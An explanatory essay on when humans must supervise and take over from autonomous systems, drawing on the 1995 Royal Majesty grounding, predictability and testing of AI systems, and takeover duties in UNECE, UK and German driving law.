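# The duty to supervise autonomous systems: how predictability decides when a human must intervene

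## People who supervise machines: roles, terms and degrees of control

Human supervision of autonomous systems means assigning a person to watch a machine that works without continuous direction, and to stop or correct it when it goes wrong. Ships' officers, pilots, power plant staff, drivers and radiologists do some of this work, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The practice is much older than modern AI, and an accident at sea in 1995 is a well-documented example of how it works and fails.

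On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board and an autopilot steering along a programmed track. The autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver that had been reliable for three and a half years. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Dead reckoning estimates a position from speed and compass heading, and here it took no account of wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot kept steering as before. For more than 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship sideways while the map display showed it on its track.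 The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart always agreed with the display. They also relied on an alarm that sounded when the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed log, and the alarm stayed silent. Comparing the receiver's position with that of the Loran-C, a separate radio navigation set, would have revealed the error. Near the end there were plainer signs, as an expected buoy did not appear and lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second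 officer, who had already told the master that he had seen the buoy, acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

### Operator, deployer and designer

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, gives the probable cause of the grounding as a combination of the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's failure to train its officers properly, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. These causes involve three roles: the ship's officers, the company responsible for training them, and the designers of the bridge system.

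The operator is the person who supervises a system while it runs and can stop or correct it, in this case the officer on watch. In some statutes, the term also covers companies. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and assigns people to supervise it. Majesty Cruise Line, the deployer in this case, had not bought the classroom and simulator training that the autopilot's maker offered. The designer builds the system and sets its limits. In statutes, the usual term for the designer is "manufacturer" or "provider".

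More than one company designed the equipment on the Royal Majesty, and part of the problem was a mismatch between their products. Raytheon built the receiver, which marked its data as invalid whenever it lost the satellites. STN Atlas built the autopilot, but its engineers had not programmed it to read that mark because they expected a failed receiver to send blanks or an unchanging position. Whoever installed the equipment also failed to connect a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm.

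The same division of roles applies to software that decides on welfare benefits, loans or job applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes providers, deployers and operators in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns deployers that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve the outcome, and that the person's presence should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The roles can overlap. A company that builds and runs its own driverless taxis is both designer and deployer.

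### What a supervisor does

Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions to turn into detailed actions and receives a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Their simplest case is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

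Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what the machine should do and when it should stop, then teaches it the plan, usually by programming it (called "instructing" in the 1984 text). The supervisor monitors the automatic operation, making small adjustments, and intervenes by interrupting the automatic control to end a task or deal with an emergency by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from the experience in order to plan better. The functions form a cycle with loops of different lengths. Adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a while, and lessons affect the next plan only after a long delay.

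On the Royal Majesty, monitoring lasted a day and a half. The first intervention came about five minutes before the ship ran aground, when it lurched and the second officer switched to manual steering. He did not know why the ship was veering off course. A person can see that something is wrong without knowing which correction would help, and a later version of the list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), includes diagnosing as a separate function between monitoring and intervening.

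Under supervisory control, the operator depends on the designer for information. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that nobody can follow every event inside a complex, partly autonomous system. Ideally, the system gives the supervisor exactly the information a particular decision requires, in a form that is easy to understand, and draws attention to failures. They add that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. On the Royal Majesty, the officers read their hourly coordinates off the same screen that showed "DR" and "SOL", and none of them noticed the letters.

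### Degrees of control

Supervisors differ in how much the machine can do without them. The usual terms refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applies these terms to weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input. These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can be misleading, so Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous when a person is nominally on the loop but supervises so little that they are effectively out of it.

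In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test, taken from the theory of computation. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program consults at certain steps. A consultation is real only if the answer can lead the program to at least two different results, and an emergency stop does not count as a result. Without a real consultation, the input alone determines the output and the person can only prevent it, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. A single real consultation at the end lets the person make the final choice, and an open-ended series of them makes the person a partner in the work. In their example, a route planner could offer one route to take or leave (trivial monitoring), offer several to choose from (a single consultation), or ask the driver question after question and end by recommending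 the train (an open-ended series).

By this test, a person who may only approve or reject each act has no more influence on its content than a person who may only press stop, although the first is commonly said to be "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, perhaps through distraction, the machine waits in the first case and carries on in the second, as the Royal Majesty did.

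Road vehicles have a scale of their own, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Three of its levels matter most for supervision:

- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the person must watch constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.
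- At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person must take over when the car requests it.
- At Level 4 the car drives itself within its operating limits, meaning the conditions for which its designer built it, and the person never has to take over while it does so.

The user stops being the driver between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, tells Level 2 users that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and Level 3 users that they are not driving even when they are in the driver's seat. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

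A Level 2 driver must spot the car's mistakes unaided, whereas a Level 3 driver may wait for the car to issue a takeover request. Waiting works only as far as the car can detect situations it cannot handle. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a common mistake about oversight, because a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if its designer gave it no way to hand over.

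### Rules, frozen models and systems that go on learning

What a supervisor can know in advance also depends on how the system came by its behaviour. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules, such as "If the satellite signal fails, switch to dead reckoning", and others can inspect them. Anyone with the right documents could have worked out before the voyage what the receiver would do. The people who need to know a rule may still never see it. During the ship's construction, STN Atlas learned that a Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nobody told the company about the dead-reckoning mode.

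Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples, from which it learns how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of writing rules for it to follow. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call such systems under-specified, meaning that they reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs harder to anticipate than those of conventional software.

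A frozen system finishes training before release, so its behaviour rules don't change in use. Test results stay true of the system itself, but the world around it may change. If a hospital buys new scanners, for example, a frozen diagnostic model can start making more errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count this decline, known as model drift, among the main reasons for oversight. They also divide oversight among different people. A radiologist correcting one patient's report does real-time oversight and may see nothing unusual, while a developer who compares results over many patients can detect the trend and retrain the model.

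Retraining produces a new frozen system, and what the operator learned about the old one may not apply to it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks organisations to re-examine their oversight procedures at every update, because a change in the system's logic can make operators' earlier training obsolete.

A continuously learning system has no such dividing line between versions. It keeps changing its behaviour in response to data while people use it, as a spam filter does when it adjusts to each message its owner marks as junk. The operator's experience of it gradually goes out of date, with no announcement to prompt a reassessment. Three and a half years of good service was not enough evidence about the receiver on the Royal Majesty, and it would be weaker evidence about a system that keeps changing.

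### Four senses of responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for an accident, they may mean different things. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish four senses of responsibility.

Role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the watch officer's duty to verify where the ship is. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, compatible with the person's other duties, and achievable with their abilities and support. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails the last condition.

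Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Under the test they adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. The loose cable, the autopilot's failure to read the invalid mark and the second officer's inaction all pass this test, and none of them rules out the others as causes.

Blame, which philosophers call moral responsibility, requires more than causation. The person must also have been able to act otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a standard of care towards others. The NTSB could not rule out that a crew member had tripped over the antenna cable. That person would have helped cause the grounding but deserve little blame for it. It is much easier to blame the second officer for the false report about the buoy.

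Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction, usually having to pay compensation in civil cases. It can be vicarious, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a vicariously responsible party need not have helped cause the harm. The standard example is an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence.

Liability to pay takes two main forms, fault liability and strict liability. Fault liability depends on a failure to take reasonable care. Its main form in common-law countries is negligence, where the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Strict liability does not depend on a lack of care. Under strict product liability, for example, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took every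 reasonable precaution. What a person could have known beforehand therefore matters much more to fault liability than to strict liability.

Gaube and colleagues observe that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Meeting these conditions remains difficult even when systems are better designed. The EDPS sensibly advises against putting into service any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, but the operator of an acceptable system will therefore seldom see it fail and will have little practice when it does.

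The Royal Majesty investigators thought the officers were probably unaware of the flaw in the position alarm. They still judged it wrong to rely on that alarm alone, because routinely comparing the GPS with the Loran-C required no knowledge of how the GPS might fail. That judgement is easy to accept for a ship with a second, independent instrument and hours to consult it. Many operators have neither, and some supervise systems whose failures even the designer cannot describe in advance. These cases raise the question of what can be required of a supervisor, given what can be known about the system.

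## What it means for a system to be predictable

What we can fairly ask of a supervisor depends partly on what the supervisor can know in advance. Predictability is how well a given person, with given information, can tell beforehand what a system will do and when it will fail. It depends on the system, the setting, the observer and the observer's information, so it can change even when the system stays the same. For example, the Royal Majesty's receiver was predictable to the Raytheon engineers who built it but not to the autopilot's designers at STN Atlas.

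*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well anyone can tell what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. A supervisor mostly needs to predict failures. Knowing how often a system will fail is different from knowing in which cases, and a person may know both without knowing what a failure will look like.

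### Two delivery robots

Suppose that two delivery robots are equally reliable. Each fails once in 1,000 trips on average, where a failure is anything that a person would have to correct. Robot A fails only at one marked crossing, which lies on 1% of its trips, so it fails on one in ten of those trips. Robot B may fail anywhere, and nobody has found any feature of a trip that makes a failure more likely. Anyone who knows about the crossing and knows each trip's route can identify in advance the 99% of Robot A's trips that will go well, but nobody can do this for any of Robot B's trips.

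Even Robot A is only partly predictable, because one in ten of its trips over the crossing fails and nobody can tell in advance which one. Failure rates also don't show how a robot fails. A robot that stops and blocks the crossing may fail as often as one that rolls into traffic, but the person watching would have to respond quite differently. Average past damage is a poor guide to the next failure because, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves) are benign, while a few are catastrophic.

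In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that an accuracy score does not show whether an agent's failures are confined to particular tasks, where people can expect them, or scattered at random. They add three measures that compare forecasts of success with what happened. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, tasks with an 80% forecast succeed 80% of the time. Forecasts discriminate well if the tasks that succeeded had higher forecasts than the tasks that failed. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

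A forecaster who gives every trip a 99.9% chance of success is perfectly calibrated for both robots. One who also knows about the crossing would score as follows:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, all trips | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate, trips over the crossing | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate, other trips | 0% | 0.1% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
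| Brier score (1 is perfect) | 0.9991 | 0.9990 |

The two robots differ sharply in discrimination but barely in Brier score, because failures are so rare that always predicting success earns a good score. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for their summary figure on predictability. This does little harm with the agents they tested, which fail far more often than once in 1,000 tasks, but it would hide most of the difference between these two robots.

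### Predictable to whom

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the observer in its definition of predictability. It gives the example of six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One car's results depend on the bends and another's on the fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting two others requires both variables. No simple formula works for the last two, and there may be no pattern in their results.

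The paper then fixes a family of predictors with a limited budget of data, time and computing power, and defines unpredictability as the lowest average error any of them can reach. Some error may remain because the predictors are too weak, because they have too little information, or because the outcome is a matter of chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads, which still has an average squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²).

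An operator supervising a system has to predict what it will do from whatever is on the screen, with perhaps a few seconds to think. A pattern that takes months of data to find can make the system predictable to its designer, but it doesn't help the operator until somebody turns it into a rule that a person can apply in time, such as "watch the marked crossing". *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise treats predictability as varying with people's capacity to understand a system and with the system's surroundings.

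The operator needs to predict only some aspects of what a system will do. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope for a surprising text, but needs to know that it will follow the outline and offend nobody. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which one can predict that a system will work. The envelope resembles the operating limits, but a designer chooses those limits, whereas people have to find the envelope from evidence about successes and failures.

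Arthur Holland Michel's study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, announced in UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), separates two kinds of predictability in military AI. Technical predictability is how far a system performs in use as it did in testing, and operational predictability is how far people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone exploring an unfamiliar building can be technically predictable, finding its way out as often as it did in trials, even though nobody can say which room it will enter next. That operational unpredictability is part of the task, since there would be little point in sending a drone if someone already knew every turn it had to take. Technical unpredictability is more worrying for a supervisor, because it means the test results were a poor guide to how the system performs in use.

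### Reliability, determinism, explanation and foreseeability

Reliability is how often a system performs correctly, and a reliable system can still be unpredictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a landmine in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). A mine that always goes off under a certain weight is highly reliable, and its mechanism is well understood, but the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. The ICRC describes knowledge of the process as predictability in the narrow sense, and knowledge of the outcome as predictability in the broad sense. A system can also be predictable without being reliable, such as a machine that always fails.

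Predictability has no settled definition, and Rabanser and colleagues count it as one part of reliability. For supervision, it is better to treat the two separately, because reliability determines how often someone will have to intervene and predictability determines whether that person can anticipate the need.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) describes robot software as deterministic in this sense. Robots still surprise people because several programs run at once on sensor data from a changing world. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help her. The robot presumably did not detect her hair as an obstacle, and she may have assumed that it would avoid her.

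Image recognition can be even harder to predict. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system might put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could see no difference between the frames. Randomness does not rule out prediction, however. Robot A's failures may be random, but they always happen at the crossing.

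People usually explain a failure after it happens. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that labels an apple as a person in a red shirt. An engineer could explain that both are blobs of red pixels of about the same size, but few people would have predicted the mistake. Conversely, even if nobody could explain how Robot A works, people could still use a list of its past failures to predict trouble at the crossing. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to prefer prediction to explanation: language models can produce human-like explanations that are not the actual ones. People can at least check a prediction of success or failure against what happens.

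Foreseeability is a legal test of whether a reasonable person in that position should have anticipated the kind of harm. The test can be met even when prediction fails. For example, nobody can say when or where Robot B will fail next, but a designer who knows its record should expect it to fail again. It is harder to decide how specific the anticipation has to be. General foreseeability means that a person can anticipate that a system will fail in some way at some time, while specific foreseeability means that they can anticipate a particular kind of failure in particular circumstances.

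Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems inevitably fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. Spazian and colleagues argue that it may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated, but that knowing all autonomous systems fail may be reason enough to anticipate harm.

A workable standard must lie between general foreseeability and foreseeing the exact event. Under the first, everyone who switched on a robot would count as having foreseen whatever it did, while under the second, hardly anyone would count as having foreseen anything. The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 lies between the two. According to Smart and colleagues, the car's sensor system mistook a truck for a cloud. Nobody could have predicted that truck on that day, but they give back-lit white objects as an example of something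 that designers should expect and test for. They also ask how many more such cases there are, and how anyone would list them.

What a person can foresee also depends on their position. Sleeping on a floor mat is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas, so a company selling vacuum cleaners in Seoul might have foreseen an accident that a designer elsewhere did not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking instead whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. This test looks stricter than the usual one, because a method may exist that no reasonable person in the defendant's position would have used.

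### What testing can establish

Most of what anyone knows about a learned system's failures comes from tests. Suppose that a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so that

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

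After 3,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Shorter tests prove less than people may expect, since a robot that fails on average once in 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. Testing alone can't practically establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target in US aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion test hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

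Engineers rely partly on knowledge of a system's design to predict its behaviour. Smart and colleagues explain that, for simple enough systems, control theory can guarantee that a small change in a sensor reading produces a predictable change in behaviour. There is no such guarantee for a modern neural network, which has millions of parameters, whereas a model of an ordinary thermostat has about three.

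A tester who suspects the crossing can send Robot A over it 29 times and have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The same chance with Robot B takes about 3,000 trips. Predictable failures therefore take fewer trips to find, but only if the tester thinks to look in the right place. If the tester leaves out the crossing, Robot A will never fail in testing, and the bound on its failure rate will shrink towards zero with more trips, even though the true rate in normal use is still one in 1,000.

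The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the tests, so a new setting weakens the inference. In a district where every trip uses a crossing like the marked one, Robot A would fail on one trip in ten, a hundred times its old rate, without any change to the robot. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every combination of inputs and outputs, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tried. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a US Department of Defense test manual, warns that "black box" components have unknown performance in scenarios outside the tests. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 runs of one route on dry afternoons are closer to a single trial for predicting how the robot handles snow.

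Strictly speaking, a software update returns n, the number of trials, to zero, because the earlier trials tested the old version. Those trials still provide some evidence if the designer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is easier after correcting a map than after retraining a network.

If a robot keeps learning, each trip tests a slightly different version of it, and a record of 3,000 clean trips reflects the average performance of its earlier versions. IDA, a US defence research institute, doubts that normal testing can cover every decision an autonomous system could face, and notes that learning in the field may modify the system's logic. *Summer Study on Autonomy*, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), concludes that conventional testing is "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts."

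Designers cannot solve this problem by thinking harder about what might happen. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why they will always miss some conditions. People will invent new objects after the system is in use. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Customers take the system to places the developers do not know. The possible combinations of events are too many to analyse. Attackers look for weaknesses that nobody prepared for. The 3/n bound also fails when there is an attacker, because a one-in-1,000 weakness is no longer rare once somebody provokes it on purpose.

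### Who can predict what

The designer has the test results and knows which conditions the tests covered. The operator can see the street, and may know that the traffic light at the marked crossing is broken today. Both must share information to anticipate a failure by Robot A, because the designer knows that the crossing is dangerous and the operator knows that the robot is about to reach it. If the designer keeps the test results private, Robot A is as unpredictable to the operator as Robot B.

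Smart and colleagues base a theory of fault on such failures to share information. Developers should tell the companies that assemble and sell systems what the sensors cannot recognise, and those companies should tell users how they have translated a request into software. Information must also go back to developers, because they cannot test for a use that nobody has mentioned. Smart and colleagues prefer specific warnings, such as that a car becomes unpredictable off paved roads, to broad disclaimers that leave users with the risk and no guidance. A specific warning is only possible when somebody has found a pattern in the failures. Nobody has found one for Robot B, so the most honest warning would be that it fails about once in 1,000 trips and that nobody knows where.

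The system itself may be able to supply a forecast. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of general assistant tasks called GAIA and on simulated customer service, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimated more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to tell failures from successes, had generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A supervisor would need good discrimination in order to check only some of the work. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing, so even a perfect rating would come too late to stop a harmful action, although it could still direct a person to the results that need checking.

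### Are learning systems inherently unpredictable?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, describes their outputs as inherently unpredictable. There is good evidence that this is true of individual acts. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the adjustable randomness set to zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Smart and colleagues go further and argue that if a large neural network controlled a thermostat, nobody could predict the effect of a small change in the setting without having seen that exact change before. This is a serious problem for a car, which never encounters the same scene twice, but less so for a thermostat, because a tester could try every setting.

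The kind and rate of failure are often much steadier. In the same experiments, agents chose similar types of action in each run and varied mainly in the order. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A supervisor who knows this knows to check refunds, even without being able to predict which one will be wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem, which implies that more information can help.

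The claim is therefore too strong for a frozen system in a stable setting, where a long record can be used to estimate how often and in what ways it fails. The claim is much more convincing for a continuously learning system, whose past failures may not resemble its next ones. Burton and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to its users' changing intentions may introduce risks that nobody could have foreseen during design. The claim is also convincing in war, the setting Holland Michel has in mind, where conditions differ from those in the tests and an enemy may be trying to deceive the system.

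People can still prepare for failures they cannot predict. Marron and colleagues recommend general rules for machines, such as slowing down when the system cannot interpret what is happening. They compare these rules with the behaviour of motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave on the road, made U-turns and drove away. Those drivers had to recognise the wave in time and have somewhere to go, but they did not have to foresee it.

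## When the law requires a person to take over

Road traffic law has the most exact rules on when a supervisor must act. Each rule has a trigger, the condition that turns a general duty to supervise into a duty to intervene now. There are four main kinds of duty. A driver may have to watch constantly and correct whatever goes wrong, respond to a takeover request from the car, or respond to obvious signs of trouble even without a request. When a vehicle has no driver, someone elsewhere may have to respond when it reports a problem.

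Technical regulations, many of them agreed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set out what a car must be able to do before it can go on sale, and national traffic laws set out what the person inside must do. A country that wants to let drivers look away from the road therefore relies on the technical regulations to ensure that the car alerts them in time.

### Watching all the time

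UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. Drivers using them stay responsible throughout and must monitor both the road and the system, partly because these systems cannot detect all their own limits. Designers must document any limit that a system cannot detect and satisfy the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. When the car detects that it is approaching or has passed a limit, it must alert the driver. But it may also pass a limit it cannot detect, so the driver must intervene whenever a situation needs correcting, whether or not the car has given an alert.

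Drivers can anticipate such situations only if they know the system's limits. Designers must explain those limits free of charge and in non-technical language, but UNECE accepts that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the explanation.

The car also has to monitor the driver. If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the slowest sequence of responses that the regulation allows is:

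1. After 5 seconds, the car requests the driver to look at the road.
2. After 8 seconds, it makes the request more insistent, with sound or vibration.
3. After 13 seconds, it instructs the driver to take unassisted control immediately.
4. After 18 seconds, it begins bringing itself to a safe stop.

At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 180 metres before the first request and 650 metres before it began to stop. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the safe stop may begin even later, up to 25 seconds after release, or 30 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

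A driver can watch the road without paying attention, and UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring systems cannot directly detect a wandering mind. The driver's duty to supervise stays the same as driving systems improve, but UNECE also warns that drivers trust better systems more and supervise them less.

More recent changes let the car do more of the driving without reducing the driver's duty to supervise it. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed rules that let Level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road safety group that considers the technology risky, reports that drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. The driver must still notice when the car steers badly or chooses a bad time to overtake. Even when the driver is responsible,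 the designer can also be held liable, as a Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla showed.

### Responding to a takeover request

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorway-type roads. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval body, describes such a system as performing the driving task instead of the driver in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The first version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and required cars to respond to emergency vehicles.

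The timing of the takeover request depends on the reason for it. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event or a fault, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. Unless there is a severe fault, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning a "minimal risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop with the hazard lights on.

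These figures determine how early the car must issue its takeover request. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking should normally be no harsher than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes 9 seconds and another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ (2 × 4)). The car must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h.

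When an event is unexpected, the car cannot guarantee the driver 10 seconds' warning. It must therefore keep driving after it issues the request, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The regulation does not require someone who was reading a moment ago to avoid a sudden obstacle. A later section covers experiments on how long people take to regain control, which show why the car needs to keep driving in the meantime.

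The car must also check that the driver is available to respond. If it does not detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. An earlier UNECE text requires that, as soon as the car issues a request, it switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for anything other than driving.

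Few drivers have had this duty, because Level 3 cars have been rare. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised the system's top speed there to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that works up to 60 km/h. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC, for pilot programmes. A month later, Mercedes-Benz launched a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot.

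Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the main event that requires the person in the driving seat to take over is a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The Act treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to monitor it this way therefore cannot qualify as self-driving.

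The person who could take control of a self-driving car is its "user-in-charge". According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms from many countries, this person must be qualified and ready to respond to a request to take over. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, even if the person has not touched the controls. An "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the car's designer, is responsible for how the car drives itself.

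Most of this is not yet in operation. *Automated Driving Roles* lists the authorisation regime as enacted but not fully in force, and the government has said it aims to complete implementation in the second half of 2027. Permits for pilot passenger services fall under a separate scheme and do not make their holders authorised self-driving entities.

### Obvious signs without a request

German law adds a second trigger to the takeover request. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, lets the driver of a highly or fully automated car turn away from the traffic and the controls, as long as the driver remains receptive enough to take over. The driver must resume control without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer hold.

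The second trigger applies if the driver either knew or should have known that they had to take over. A driver who glances up, sees snow covering the lane markings and knows that the system needs those markings cannot wait for a request. The "should have known" alternative prevents drivers from escaping the duty by ignoring a plain sign. The word "obvious" limits this alternative, because otherwise drivers would have to look for signs of trouble, which would defeat the purpose of letting them turn their attention away.

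"Intended use" means use within the limits the designer has described. The test is therefore whether the car has left those limits, which a dangerous-looking road alone does not show. A driver needs some knowledge of the system to judge this. Heavy rain may be an obvious reason to take over one car but normal for another, so a driver who changes cars may have to relearn which circumstances are obvious.

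In German law, "without delay" usually means without culpable hesitation, which leaves the driver time to look up and understand the situation. The duty can start only once there is something the driver recognises or ought to recognise. Similarly, under the law of war, the duty to cancel an attack starts once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Other standards include a narrower version of this duty. Under the SAE definition in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), from a European project on vehicle terminology, a Level 3 user must be receptive to takeover requests and to evident system failures that affect driving. *Automated Driving Roles* describes a similar rule in a Chinese national standard. An evident system failure might be a broken suspension part that makes the car pull sharply to one side. Snow on the lane markings would not count, although it could trigger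 the German duty.

Britain considered a duty of this kind but did not include it in the 2024 Act. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked whether it should be an offence for a user-in-charge who is aware of a risk of serious injury to fail to take reasonable steps to avert it. The offence would have been narrower than the German test because it required actual awareness, but broader because it covered any serious danger, even within the system's limits.

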